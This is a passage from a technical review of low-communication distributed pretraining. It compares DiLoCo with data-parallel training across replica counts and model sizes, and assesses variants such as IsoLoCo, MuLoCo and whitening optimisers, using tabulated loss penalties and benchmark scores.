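Imperfect settings may explain some of this. The researchers predicted the learning rates and batch sizes for the two largest models from the smaller ones instead of tuning them directly. The measured figures above use predictions from a formula fitted to all values of M together. With settings from separate fits for each value of M, the loss of one-replica DiLoCo at 10 billion parameters was 2.103 instead of 2.086, a difference of 0.8%, which is larger than any penalty in the table. Four replicas did worse than data-parallel training with either set of predictions, but data-parallel training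 was not tuned at these sizes either.

The power law is another weak point. A curve of the form A × N^α falls towards zero as models grow, but the actual loss has to level off above zero because real text is partly unpredictable. At 10 billion parameters, the data-parallel curve predicts a loss of 2.020, and the measured loss was 2.090, about 3.5% higher. The predicted crossings depend on differences of a few tenths of a per cent, so an error of that size matters unless it is the same for every method.

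For eight replicas, the crossing at 10 billion parameters is a weak prediction. If the penalty halves with every tenfold increase in model size, it is about 0.7% at 10 billion parameters and 0.35% at 100 billion, and it never reaches zero. This rule fits the measured sizes at least as well as the power laws do, but nobody has tested it at larger ones.

### How loss depends on the number of replicas

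The separate curves cannot predict anything for a number of replicas that the researchers did not try. For that they need a formula that contains M. Charles and colleagues fitted a joint power law:

loss = 19.226 × N^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116

Each doubling of M raises the predicted loss by 0.8% (a factor of 2^0.0116), and going from one replica to eight raises it by 2.4%. Because M and N appear in separate factors, these percent increases are the same for every model size.

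The measurements contradict the formula on both points. Going from one replica to eight adds a penalty of 4.0% for the smallest model and 1.5% for the 2.4-billion-parameter one. The penalty also varies between doublings. At 2.4 billion parameters, going from one replica to two adds 0.26%, from two to four 0.39%, and from four to eight 0.81%. Each doubling adds more than the last at the other sizes too, except at 1.3 billion parameters, where going from two replicas to four adds less than going from one to two.

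The researchers also compared four types of formula. They fitted each one to the models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and measured how far its predictions were from the actual losses at 2.4 billion.

| Formula for the loss | Average error at 2.4 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| A × N^α × M^β | 0.44% |
| A × N^α × M^β + C | 0.35% |
| A × N^(α + βM) + C | 0.25% |
| A × N^α + B × M^β + C | 0.43% |

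C is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Adding this floor to the power law lets the percentage increase in loss from splitting shrink as models grow, because the floor makes up a growing share of the total. The last formula adds a term for M, so eight replicas would raise the loss by the same absolute amount at every model size. But in the data, the increase over one replica falls from 0.139 at 35 million parameters to 0.034 at 2.4 billion.

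The third formula fits best. It puts M in the exponent of N, so the part of the loss above the floor grows exponentially with the number of replicas. Exponential growth is nearly linear at first, and at 2.4 billion parameters the loss rises almost linearly, by 0.004 to 0.006 for each added replica.

The power law and the exponential formula differ little up to eight replicas but diverge quickly beyond that. A power law in M and a straight line can both be drawn through the measured losses for one and eight replicas at 2.4 billion parameters. Any exponential curve through the same two points lies above the line beyond eight replicas, so the line gives a lower bound on what the exponential formula could predict there.

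| M | Penalty if loss follows a power law in M | Penalty if loss rises in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| 16 | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| 64 | 2.6% | 12.8% |
| 128 | 3.1% | 26.1% |

In the third formula, the exponent on model size is α + βM. The α term is negative, which is why larger models do better, but βM is positive and grows with every replica. With enough replicas the sum becomes positive, and the formula then predicts a higher loss for a larger model than for a smaller one. No experiment has shown this, so the formula cannot be right for very large M, however well it fits up to eight.

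Its better fit is also weak evidence for it. An average error of 0.25% is about as large as the measured difference between one replica and two at that size. The researchers started each fit from 256 random points and kept the one that best predicted the 2.4-billion-parameter losses, so they chose the formula partly using the same losses they tested it on. The fitting procedure also mattered more than the type of formula. The plain joint power law had an average error of 1.2% when they fitted it by ordinary linear regression and 0.44% when they used the more elaborate procedure. Charles and colleagues leave the correct form as an open problem. Horoi and colleagues experimented with smaller models, and their losses at 64 replicas lie between the two kinds of curve.

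### Benchmark scores with eight replicas

Nobody has published the evaluation loss of an eight-replica run at 4 or 10 billion parameters in the Google series, so the best evidence for larger models comes from benchmark scores. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google DeepMind and Google Research, describes a version of DiLoCo in which the replicas do not wait for one another, mainly so that a run can continue when chips fail. This version also combines the outer gradients differently, so its results are not a test of the original method.

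The team trained versions of Google's Gemma 4 model on text and images, using either data-parallel training or eight replicas. They gave each model seven text tests, mostly of common sense and school science, and seven tests of understanding images, charts and documents. The table gives the average scores out of 100. It uses recalculated averages for the smallest model because the printed averages do not match its individual scores.

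| Parameters | Training tokens | Text, data-parallel | Text, M = 8 | Vision, data-parallel | Vision, M = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26 billion | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| 5 billion | 72 billion | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| 9 billion | 141 billion | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |

The team concludes that Decoupled DiLoCo matches data-parallel training at every size. The text averages support this, but the vision averages are lower with eight replicas at all three sizes. Data-parallel training scored higher in 18 of the 21 individual vision comparisons.

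The small lead on text at 5 and 9 billion parameters comes entirely from one test, BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Without it, data-parallel training is ahead by 0.2 points at both sizes. BoolQ is also noisy. Two eight-replica runs of the 2-billion-parameter model differed only in whether the team simulated chip failures, but the run without failures scored 55.8 and the run with them scored 62.0.

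Scores like these are too coarse to reveal a 1% penalty in loss. Between the 2-billion and 5-billion-parameter models, computation rose about sevenfold, and the data-parallel averages rose by 7.4 points on text and 11.1 on vision. If scores rise steadily with the logarithm of computation, a 1% penalty would lower the text average by about 0.8 points and the vision average by about 1.2. Noise could easily hide a drop of 0.8 points on text. On vision, the measured deficits average 1.2 points. The results are therefore compatible with no penalty on text, but also with a penalty of around 1% on both text and vision.

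Longer training seems to close the gap. After training on 1.3 trillion tokens, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 64.9 on text and 52.1 on vision with eight replicas, compared with 64.5 and 50.6 with data-parallel training. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens also had nearly equal scores, with 69.8 against 70.1 on text and 58.8 against 58.7 on vision. These runs used far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which is closer to how developers train small models for practical use.

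### Scores after further training

A pretrained model only continues text, so developers train it further on dialogues and worked examples to make a chatbot. A weakness that hardly affects the pretrained model's scores could matter more at that stage. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, using nanochat, a small open-source program that covers every stage of building a chatbot. They trained a model of about 550 million parameters with eight replicas, synchronising every 100 steps in pretraining and every 30 steps in the two later stages, which used dialogues and then examples of good answers.

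After pretraining, the DiLoCo model looked only moderately worse, scoring 0.179 on CORE, a combined benchmark for pretrained models, against 0.207 for data-parallel training. The difference was much larger after the later stages. In the hybrid run, Acker and colleagues used DiLoCo only for pretraining and then switched to data-parallel training.

| Test after the final stage | Data-parallel | DiLoCo throughout | Hybrid |
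|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 43.6% | 24.0% | 24.7% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science) | 32.0% | 24.3% | 26.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 33.0% | 24.7% | 24.5% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.6% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 7.4% | 6.1% | 3.7% |

The first three tests are multiple choice, mostly with four options, so guessing would produce a score near 25%. Since the hybrid run did no better, Acker and colleagues conclude that DiLoCo had damaged the model's internal representations in a way that later training could not repair.

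The pretraining run by Acker and colleagues, however, had a loss 0.15 to 0.20 higher than data-parallel training. This is three to four times the gap of 0.045 that Charles and colleagues measured at Google with the same model size and number of replicas. Acker and colleagues still say that their results replicate the trends of the Google study. They synchronised less often and took their settings from that study instead of tuning them for nanochat, which uses a mixture of AdamW and Muon as its inner optimisers.

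The experiment also cannot separate the effect of splitting from the effect of a higher loss. That would have required comparing the DiLoCo model with a data-parallel model stopped early at the same loss. If the data-parallel model also scored no better than chance after the later stages, the cause would be the higher pretraining loss and not some other effect of DiLoCo. Small models may need to reach a certain level before they can learn to answer multiple-choice questions at all, so a modest difference in loss could produce a large difference in scores.

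*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* reports a similar test with a different outcome. The Google team gave the 5-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens identical further training. The eight-replica model did worse on MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge, with 18.6 against 21.4. It was slightly ahead on a multilingual test and on programming, and far ahead on GSM8K, with 35.4 against 23.8. Much of that GSM8K lead may be chance, because a second eight-replica model, trained with simulated chip failures, scored only 28.7. Neither eight-replica model collapsed, which suggests that a well-tuned run with eight replicas can go through further training normally and that the failure in nanochat came from its setup or its high loss. Both eight-replica models scored lower on MMLU-Pro, though, and an average over the four tests would hide this.

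## Sixteen to 128 replicas: the measured penalty

With total computation fixed, each doubling of replicas raises the loss by more than the previous doubling. In the longest series of runs, the penalty for a 178-million-parameter model was 4.3% with 16 replicas and 16.5% with 128. That model and its batches were tiny by current standards, so these figures may overstate what a large developer would lose. For models above a billion parameters, the known comparisons with a matched data-parallel run stop at 16 replicas.

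### Early tests

In the original DiLoCo paper's sweep of up to 64 replicas, each replica added its own data and computation, so the largest run used roughly 2.1 trillion tokens. For a 150-million-parameter model, that is about 14,000 tokens per parameter, compared with the usual 20.

Going from 16 to 64 replicas quadrupled the data but changed perplexity by less than 0.1, whether the researchers split the text at random or into clusters of similar text. Splitting may have cancelled the benefit of the extra data, or the model may have been too small to learn much more from it. The paper doesn't include a data-parallel run with 64 times the data, which would have distinguished between these explanations.

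The sweep showed that DiLoCo stays stable with 64 replicas, whereas an earlier study of image recognition by Ortiz and colleagues (2021) had found that local SGD got worse with 16 or more. Douillard and colleagues still listed the diminishing returns beyond eight replicas as a limitation. Another limitation they listed was that DiLoCo uses data and computation less efficiently than ordinary training, because the outer step in effect uses too large a batch. They added that giving each replica a smaller batch would destabilise its training. Splitting a fixed global batch among many replicas requires such small batches.

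In 2024, Jaghouar and colleagues tested whether additional replicas make good use of their computation, using at most eight. They concluded that extra replicas do not speed up early training the way a larger data-parallel batch does, and that four replicas were better than eight for a run of 44,000 steps. At 88,000 steps, the penalty for eight replicas relative to data-parallel training was only 0.1%, but the model had by then trained on about 2,500 tokens per parameter, so this result is weak evidence about runs of ordinary length. With 1.1 billion parameters and four replicas, the penalty was 1.0% at H = 125 and 2.4% at H = 500.

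### Equal computation with up to 128 replicas

Horoi and colleagues measured plain DiLoCo as a baseline for their new method. Their results agree closely with Google's up to eight replicas and extend to 128. They trained every model on 20 tokens per parameter with H = 30, and kept the global batch at 524,000 tokens for the 178-million-parameter model and about 2 million for the 512-million-parameter model. Data-parallel training reached losses of 2.881 and 2.633, respectively. In the table, "rise" is the percentage increase in loss over the run with half as many replicas.

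| M | Loss, 178 million | Penalty | Rise | Loss, 512 million | Penalty | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.869 | −0.4% | – | 2.630 | −0.1% | – |
| 2 | 2.882 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.639 | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| 4 | 2.911 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.653 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 2.950 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 2.675 | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| 16 | 3.005 | 4.3% | 1.9% | 2.706 | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| 32 | 3.077 | 6.8% | 2.4% | 2.767 | 5.1% | 2.3% |
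| 64 | 3.195 | 10.9% | 3.8% | 2.863 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| 128 | 3.355 | 16.5% | 5.0% | not run | – | – |

(The larger model ran out of memory with 128 replicas.)

For both models, the rise gets larger with each doubling of the number of replicas. For the smaller model, the rise from 64 replicas to 128 is about ten times the rise from one to two. These are single runs, but the differences at the bottom of the table are far too large to be noise.

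Training with many replicas wastes a lot of computation. With 64 replicas, the 512-million-parameter model reached a loss of 2.863, only slightly better than the 2.881 that the 178-million-parameter model reached with data-parallel training. The larger model has 2.9 times as many parameters and trained on 2.9 times as many tokens, so it used about eight times the computation. If loss follows a power law through the two data-parallel runs, data-parallel training could have matched the 64-replica run with about a seventh of its computation, and the 16-replica run with about half.

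Outer momentum does not cause the growing penalty, because the loss rose even faster when the same researchers ran DiLoCo without it. In those runs the loss went from 2.887 with one replica to 3.601 with 128, an increase of 25%. Momentum lowered the loss by 0.018 with one replica and by 0.246 with 128.

### Why runs with few replicas did not predict this

Charles and colleagues fitted a joint power law to runs with one to eight replicas. It predicts that each doubling of the number of replicas raises the loss by the same 0.8%, which adds up to 3.3% between eight replicas and 128. The measured rise was 13.7%. For the larger model, the formula predicts a rise of 2.4% between eight and 64 replicas, and the measured rise was 7.0%.

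Refitting the power law to the smaller model does not help much. A power law through that model's losses at one and eight replicas gives a loss of 3.06 at 128 replicas, well below the measured 3.355. A straight line through the same two points gives 4.34, far too high.

The extra loss grows more slowly than the number of replicas, though not by much. Compared with one replica, eight added 0.081 to the smaller model's loss and 128 added 0.486, so 16 times as many replicas increased the extra loss sixfold. In the larger model, going from eight to 64 replicas multiplied the extra loss by about five. The theoretical bound on Adam's single-step error is proportional to M − 1, which would allow faster growth.

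The penalty does not level off in either series. But a curve fitted to two small models is a poor basis for predicting the penalty at 500 replicas, and almost as poor for a model a thousand times larger, partly because each replica had so little text to train on.

### Two sequences per replica

The smaller model's global batch of 524,000 tokens, split across 128 replicas, gives each replica 4,096 tokens per step, or two sequences of 2,048 tokens. No developer would choose such a small batch for a replica that occupies a whole site.

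A batch this small gives AdamW little text from which to estimate the typical size of each weight's gradient. Horoi and colleagues kept β₂, which sets how far back this estimate reaches, at 0.95 throughout, so the estimate mostly covers the last 20 steps. Those steps contain about 10 million tokens in data-parallel training, but about 82,000 in one of 128 replicas. Under the theory, β₂ should have been higher so that each replica's estimate covered more steps, and this might have lowered the penalty.

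The rest of the tuning was fairly thorough. For the smaller model, the researchers searched for the best inner learning rate, outer learning rate and momentum at every number of replicas. For the larger model, they reused the outer settings and searched only the inner learning rate. With eight or more replicas, the best momentum was always 0.9, the highest value they tried, so a higher value might have done better.

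They did not tune the global batch, though. Charles and colleagues found that the best global batch grew roughly as M to the power 0.34, where M is the number of replicas, in tests with up to eight replicas. If that trend continues, the best global batch for 128 replicas would be about five times as large as for one. Each replica would then have about 1/25 of the single-replica batch instead of 1/128.

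All of this suggests that the 16.5% is too high. How much of the penalty comes from small batches themselves is harder to tell. Comparing the two models gives a partial check. The larger model had four times the global batch, so each replica in an eight-replica run processed as many tokens per step as each replica in a two-replica run of the smaller model.

| Tokens per replica in each step | Penalty, 178 million parameters | Penalty, 512 million parameters |
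|---|---|---|
| 262,000 | 0.0% (M = 2) | 1.6% (M = 8) |
| 131,000 | 1.0% (M = 4) | 2.8% (M = 16) |
| 66,000 | 2.4% (M = 8) | 5.1% (M = 32) |
| 33,000 | 4.3% (M = 16) | 8.7% (M = 64) |

In each row, the run with four times as many replicas has at least twice the penalty, even though its model is larger and larger models usually have smaller penalties. If only the size of each replica's batch mattered, the two penalties would be about equal. A larger model does need a larger batch, but on the Google study's fit, the best batch for the 512-million-parameter model is only about 1.6 times as large, too little to make up for four times as many replicas.

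The runs by Koneputugodage and colleagues are a more direct test. Going from eight replicas to 16 added 3.0 points to the penalty when they halved each replica's batch and 2.6 when they left it unchanged, so the smaller batch appears to account for only 0.4 points. However, the run with unchanged batches had half as many outer steps, which probably also raised its penalty.

Both comparisons fit the explanation based on AdamW. The distortion depends on how much noisier one replica's gradient is than the gradient of the whole batch, and that ratio is √M whatever the batch size. A very small batch probably makes the problem worse, but a bigger one does not remove it.

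### Whether the larger batches of frontier runs would help

Large training runs use far larger batches than these experiments. In *MuLoCo*, for example, Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 15-billion-parameter model with 16 million tokens per batch. Splitting that batch among 128 replicas would give each one 125,000 tokens per step, about as many as each replica had in the four-replica run of the 178-million-parameter model, where the penalty was 1.0%.

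That is not a good reason to expect a 1.0% penalty from 128 replicas. Developers can use such large batches because the gradients in large runs are noisy enough for more averaging to help. The limit is the critical batch size, which Thérien and colleagues define as the largest batch whose final loss is within 1% of the best achievable. If a developer already trains near that limit, each of 128 replicas gets 1/128 of what the model can use, just as in the small experiment. The table above gives another reason for doubt, since the penalty rose with M even in the rows where each replica's batch stayed the same size.

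There are better reasons to expect a smaller penalty at the frontier. One is that long runs would still have many outer steps after a large increase in batch size. The 178-million-parameter model trained for only about 6,800 steps, with about 226 outer steps. A global batch five times as large would have left it with about 45, and training with so few seems to be harmful in itself. A 100-billion-parameter model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, with 16 million tokens per batch, takes about 125,000 steps. With a global batch five times as large, it would still have more than 800 outer steps at H = 30.

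A larger model also seems to reduce the penalty, though less when there are many replicas. Between the 178-million and 512-million-parameter models, the penalty fell by about a third with eight or 16 replicas, but by only a quarter with 32 and a fifth with 64. The larger model also had the larger global batch, so either difference could have caused the improvement. If the trend for 64 replicas continued, their penalty would be about 3% at 100 billion parameters. This estimate extrapolates from only two points across a 200-fold increase in size, so it is little more than a guess.

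Small models can't settle the question. Giving each of 128 replicas 131,000 tokens per step requires a global batch of nearly 17 million tokens, and at that size the 178-million-parameter model would use up its whole training budget in about 210 steps. A proper test needs a model large enough to train for many thousands of steps at that batch size, and a tuned data-parallel run for comparison. Both runs would be expensive, and the large-batch, many-replica case remains untested.

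### Sixteen replicas above a billion parameters

Two papers compare plain DiLoCo on 16 replicas with data-parallel training for models with more than a billion parameters. Both used H = 100. The penalties below are converted from their perplexities.

| Source | Parameters | Training text | M = 8 | M = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koneputugodage and colleagues | 1.5 billion | Web text | 2.2% | 4.8% and 5.2% |
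| *NoLoCo* | 1.3 billion | Reddit posts | 2.3% | 2.3% and 2.6% |
| *NoLoCo* | 1.3 billion | Web text (C4) | 5.0% | 6.3% and 7.2% |
| *NoLoCo* | 6.8 billion | Reddit posts | not run | 4.0% |
| *NoLoCo* | 6.8 billion | Web text (C4) | not run | 3.5% |

The penalties range from 2.3% to 7.2%, and most are above the 2.8% that the carefully tuned 512-million-parameter model had with 16 replicas. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that larger models lose less, because these runs synchronised less than a third as often and neither team retuned the outer settings for each number of replicas.

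*NoLoCo* in particular seems to overstate the penalty. With 16 replicas, its 125-million-parameter model had a penalty of 8.8% on C4, about twice what Horoi and colleagues found for a slightly larger model. *NoLoCo* took its inner learning rates from earlier studies and used an outer learning rate of 0.7 in every run, though it lowered the momentum to 0.3 after this worked better than 0.9.

The results are also noisy. The two figures for the 1.3-billion-parameter model with 16 replicas differ by almost a percentage point on C4. They come from runs with different numbers of chips per replica, which should hardly affect DiLoCo's final loss. So it is unclear what to make of the 6.8-billion-parameter model, whose penalty was smaller than the 1.3-billion-parameter model's on C4 but larger on Reddit posts. The larger model also trained on at most seven or eight tokens per parameter, well short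 of the usual 20.

Thérien and colleagues ran the largest controlled comparison, with six models of 15 billion parameters each. For both AdamW and Muon, they trained one model with data parallelism, one with DiLoCo on one replica, and one with DiLoCo on 16. They tuned the settings on models of 150 million to 3.1 billion parameters and extrapolated them to 15 billion.

At the smaller sizes, they too found that the penalty grows with the number of replicas. Their main result at 15 billion parameters is that 16 replicas using Muon matched data-parallel training with AdamW on benchmarks. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train at 16 sites, but it understates the harm from splitting, because Muon is often the better optimiser and a developer with one large site could use it too. They also report a fairer comparison, in which the 16-replica Muon run nearly matched the one-replica Muon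 run.

*AutoLoCo* (2026) also describes training with 16 replicas spread over separate machines, but that experiment fine-tuned an already trained model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, on one pass through a set of dialogues. The replicas started from good weights and had little time to drift apart, so the experiment is not evidence about the penalty for splitting pretraining.

### Large public runs without a baseline

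The best-known public runs at this scale are INTELLECT-1 (2024), which trained a 10-billion-parameter model on machines in several countries, and Covenant-72B (2026), in which participants who did not have to trust one another trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet. Horoi and colleagues cite both among the largest earlier efforts, which had roughly 16 to 20 replicas.

These runs show that low-communication training can produce a working model of that size with that many participants. They cannot show how much better the model would have been with data-parallel training, because neither team trained the same model on the same tokens that way. Comparisons with the benchmark scores of other models of similar size don't measure the penalty either, since those models also differ in their training text, architecture and length of training. Any of these differences could easily affect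 the scores more than a penalty of a few per cent would.

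## Changes to the algorithm that reduce the penalty

Developers can lower the penalty by retuning the training settings for each number of replicas, by changing how the outer step combines the replicas' changes, or by replacing AdamW inside each replica. For a model of 512 million parameters on 96 replicas, changing the inner optimiser alone cut the penalty from about 12% to 2%. The loss still depends on the number of replicas after any of these changes. Several of them also improve training at a single site, so the gain is smaller when measured against the best single-site run. Some changes that reduce waiting time make the loss rise faster as replicas are added.

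### Settings that should change with M

The outer learning rate is the easiest setting to adjust because a developer can tune it on a small model. Horoi and colleagues tuned DiLoCo on a 178-million-parameter model for every number of replicas from 1 to 128. The best outer learning rate rose from 0.5 with one replica to 0.7 with eight and 1.0 with 128, and the best momentum rose from 0.8 to 0.9.

Together, these two increases quadruple the total effect of each averaged outer gradient from one replica to 128. Because of momentum, each gradient keeps moving the shared weights in later rounds, so its total effect is η/(1 − μ) times its own length. This multiple is 2.5 with one replica, 7 with eight and 10 with 128.

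Larger outer steps make sense because averaging shortens the update when the replicas disagree. In the extreme case where 16 outer gradients are equally long and at right angles to one another, their average is a quarter as long as each one.

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo directly counteracts the shortening with radial-directional averaging, which averages the lengths of the outer gradients separately from their directions, then combines the two results. The 16 outer gradients in the example would then produce an update as long as any one of them. This should avoid some retuning, but a higher outer learning rate has a similar effect, and neither removes the distortion that AdamW causes in each replica. The benchmark results for eight replicas don't isolate the effect of this averaging rule, because those replicas also did not wait for one another.

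The global batch should also grow with the number of replicas, M. In the Google study's fit, the best global batch size is proportional to M^0.34, so going from two replicas to 16 multiplies it by 8^0.34, or about 2. If a two-replica run works best with a million tokens per step, or 500,000 per replica, a 16-replica run should use about 2.03 million, or 127,000 per replica. Each replica's batch is then about a quarter as large, and its gradient noise doubles. With a fixed global batch, each replica's batch would be an eighth as large, and its noise would rise 2.8-fold. However, doubling the global batch halves the number of steps for the same number of tokens. The fit covers one to eight replicas, so the figure for 16 is an extrapolation.

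AdamW's memory of past gradients, set by β₂, should also lengthen as M rises, though most studies leave it alone. Belilovsky and colleagues adapted a rule from small-batch training that holds this memory constant in tokens instead of steps:

β₂ for M replicas = (β₂ for one replica)^(1/M)

If a β₂ of 0.95 suits one replica, eight replicas need 0.9936 and 64 need 0.9992, which lengthens the memory from about 20 steps to about 1,250. In a 512-million-parameter model with 64 replicas, changing only β₂ lowered DiLoCo's loss from 2.884 to 2.849 and its penalty from 9.0% to 7.7%. It is unclear how far to trust this gain, because the researchers say they also used the rule in their main comparison of optimisers, but the loss for AdamW there is 2.881, almost the same as without the rule.

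### IsoLoCo: evening out the averaged update

IsoLoCo changes what happens after the replicas average their outer gradients, and it relies on singular values. A weight matrix turns one list of numbers into another, and its outer gradient is a matrix of the same shape. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one pattern in the input and produces one pattern in the output. Each piece has a singular value, which measures its strength.

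1. The replicas take H inner steps with AdamW and average their outer gradients, as in DiLoCo.
2. For each weight matrix, the algorithm splits the averaged outer gradient Δ into its pieces, written Δ = UΣVᵀ. U and V hold the output and input patterns, and Σ holds the singular values.
3. It replaces every singular value with their mean, σ̄, which gives σ̄UVᵀ. Parameters that are not matrices stay as they are.
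4. It applies the usual Nesterov momentum step to the result.

For example, a matrix with singular values of 10, 1 and 1 would have all three changed to 4. The update keeps the same directions but weights them equally. This requires no extra communication between replicas, since every site can do the calculation on the average it already has.

Horoi and colleagues found this method by testing five techniques from model merging as replacements for plain averaging. With eight replicas and no outer momentum, plain averaging gave a loss of 2.990. Two techniques that discard part of each replica's update did slightly worse, and their results were best when they discarded the least. Evening out the singular values gave a loss of 2.929, and adding momentum lowered the loss to 2.889.

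The table compares the penalties of DiLoCo and IsoLoCo, both relative to data-parallel AdamW.

| M | DiLoCo, 178 million | IsoLoCo, 178 million | DiLoCo, 512 million | IsoLoCo, 512 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4% | −1.4% | −0.1% | −1.7% |
| 4 | 1.0% | −0.6% | 0.8% | −1.3% |
| 8 | 2.4% | 0.3% | 1.6% | −0.9% |
| 16 | 4.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | −0.2% |
| 32 | 6.8% | 3.9% | 5.1% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 10.9% | 6.3% | 8.7% | 3.2% |
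| 128 | 16.5% | 9.7% | not run | not run |

With 16 replicas, the larger model slightly outperformed data-parallel AdamW. But the loss still rises with every doubling of M, and in the smaller model each doubling raises it by more than the last, as with DiLoCo. For a one-billion-parameter model with eight replicas, IsoLoCo reached a loss of 2.421, against DiLoCo's 2.450. This 1.2% improvement is smaller than the 2.1% and 2.4% at the two smaller sizes, so the benefit may shrink as models grow.

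Most of IsoLoCo's gain comes from weakening a few dominant directions. In the eight-replica test, shrinking only the strongest directions reduced the loss by about 90% as much as full IsoLoCo did.

IsoLoCo helps less when the replicas synchronise rarely. With eight replicas, its advantage over DiLoCo fell from 2.1% at H = 30 to 0.6% at H = 240, which matters for sites whose slow links force long intervals.

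It also needs careful tuning. As the number of replicas rose from eight to 128, the best inner learning rate fell from 0.00138 to 0.00012 and the best outer learning rate rose from 1.8 to 9.8. Under Agarwala's theory for plain SGD, the rates should also change in this direction. The extra computation is a smaller problem. Finding the singular values exactly is slow on AI chips, but an approximate method shortened the whole run by about 15% and raised the loss by only 0.45%.

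### MuLoCo: Muon inside each replica

MuLoCo is DiLoCo with Muon instead of AdamW as the inner optimiser for most weight matrices. Muon keeps a running sum of recent gradients and, at every inner step, makes the singular values of that sum roughly equal. MuLoCo therefore evens out the singular values of each replica's steps before averaging, whereas IsoLoCo evens out those of the average once per round.

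To see why this might help, Thérien and colleagues took partly trained models of 416 million parameters and trained them for another 30 steps with 2 to 16 replicas. They then compared each averaged outer gradient with the one a single replica produced from the same amount of data. The directions of these gradients were more similar with Muon than with AdamW, and the similarity fell more slowly as the number of replicas rose. Muon's steps also had nearly the same length in every replica, while AdamW's varied erratically in length. The researchers say these measurements fit their explanation but do not prove it.

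In tuned runs at up to 3.1 billion parameters, MuLoCo with more than two replicas had a smaller penalty relative to data-parallel Muon than DiLoCo had relative to data-parallel AdamW. With 16 replicas, both methods' penalties shrank as the models grew. At 3.1 billion parameters, MuLoCo also tolerated batches two to four times as large as DiLoCo did, up to about 8 million tokens. A batch of that size split among 16 replicas would give each replica about half a million tokens.

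The runs at 15 billion parameters did not confirm this advantage.

| Inner optimiser | Data-parallel loss | M = 1 | M = 16 | Penalty, M = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.887 | 1.891 | 1.906 | 1.0% |
| Muon | 1.864 | 1.884 | 1.917 | 2.8% |

With 16 replicas, Muon had a higher loss than AdamW and a larger penalty. Thérien and colleagues describe 16-replica MuLoCo as nearly matching the one-replica version. That is fair for the average benchmark scores (65.9 and 67.0), but the losses differ by 1.7%. The comparison between Muon and AdamW is not a clean test of the optimisers, because both 16-replica runs used extrapolated settings and the Muon run used a larger batch, which shortens training but can raise the loss. The AdamW result is still encouraging, since a 1.0% penalty with 16 replicas is well below the 2.8% that Horoi and colleagues measured at 512 million parameters.

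Horoi and colleagues also combined the two methods, using Muon for the inner steps and IsoLoCo's outer step. With eight replicas of the 178-million-parameter model, the combination did about as well as either method alone. With 32 or more replicas, it had the lowest loss of the methods they tried. Its loss was 0.13% lower than MuLoCo's with 32 replicas and 1.63% lower with 128. Compared with IsoLoCo using AdamW, its loss was 0.60% lower with 32 replicas and 0.92% lower with 128. At 128 replicas, this implies a penalty of about 8.7% relative to data-parallel AdamW, compared with 9.7% for IsoLoCo using AdamW. The gain is modest because both methods even out singular values.

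### Optimisers that spread the noise evenly

Two other inner optimisers, SOAP and SPlus, did better than Muon with many replicas. Both use past gradients to rotate each weight matrix's update onto axes along which its entries vary roughly independently. SOAP then rescales each entry as AdamW would, while SPlus keeps only its sign, and both rotate the result back. This process, called whitening, spreads the random part of the update about equally over all directions.

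Belilovsky and colleagues argue that AdamW concentrates noise where it does the most damage. With 64 replicas, they found the direction in which each optimiser's updates varied most and measured how sharply the loss curved along it. The curvature was 460 to 730 times that of a random direction for AdamW, 47 to 100 times for Muon, about 5 times for SOAP and 1.5 times for SPlus. Where the loss curves sharply, even a small error can raise it substantially. This fits IsoLoCo's gain from weakening a few strong directions. But they measured each optimiser at one point in its own training run, so the differences may partly reflect the point each run had reached.

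They also compared the four optimisers on the same 512-million-parameter model, with H = 30. The penalties in the middle columns are relative to data-parallel training with the same optimiser. The last column compares each 96-replica run with data-parallel SOAP, the best single-site run.

| Inner optimiser | Data-parallel loss | M = 8 | M = 32 | M = 64 | M = 96 | M = 96, relative to best single-site run |
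|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.646 | 1.7% | 5.3% | 8.9% | 11.8% | 15.4% |
| Muon | 2.586 | 1.1% | 3.5% | 5.9% | 7.7% | 8.7% |
| SOAP | 2.563 | 0.6% | 2.1% | 3.4% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| SPlus | 2.610 | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

With 96 replicas, SPlus has less than half SOAP's penalty, but mostly because SPlus is a weaker optimiser at a single site. SOAP has a lower loss with up to 32 replicas, and SPlus has only a slightly lower loss with 64 and 96.

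Both optimisers need more memory than Muon because they store two additional matrices for every weight matrix. That would be a serious obstacle for replicas on a few rented chips, but it should matter less if each replica has a whole data centre, where the chips can share the storage.

### Changes that hide the waiting time

In ordinary DiLoCo, the replicas stop training while they exchange outer gradients. *LACCO* describes a test with four replicas of a 500-million-parameter model and links of 0.5 gigabits a second, in which each exchange took 49 seconds for every 52 seconds of computation. Several methods let the replicas keep training during the exchange, but without its result.

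Delayed DiLoCo applies each averaged outer gradient one round late. The update is then out of date, because the replicas calculated it from older weights. Eager DiLoCo tries to repair this by having each replica replace its own late contribution with its newest one, which it already has. Replica m applies

(newest outer gradient of replica m + previous outer gradients of the other M − 1 replicas) ÷ M

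The fresh share of this update falls from half with two replicas to a sixteenth with 16. Each replica also applies a slightly different update, so they no longer restart from the same weights and can drift apart over many rounds.

LACCO avoids both problems by keeping two versions of the shared weights, a main version and a lookahead version, and training from them in turn.

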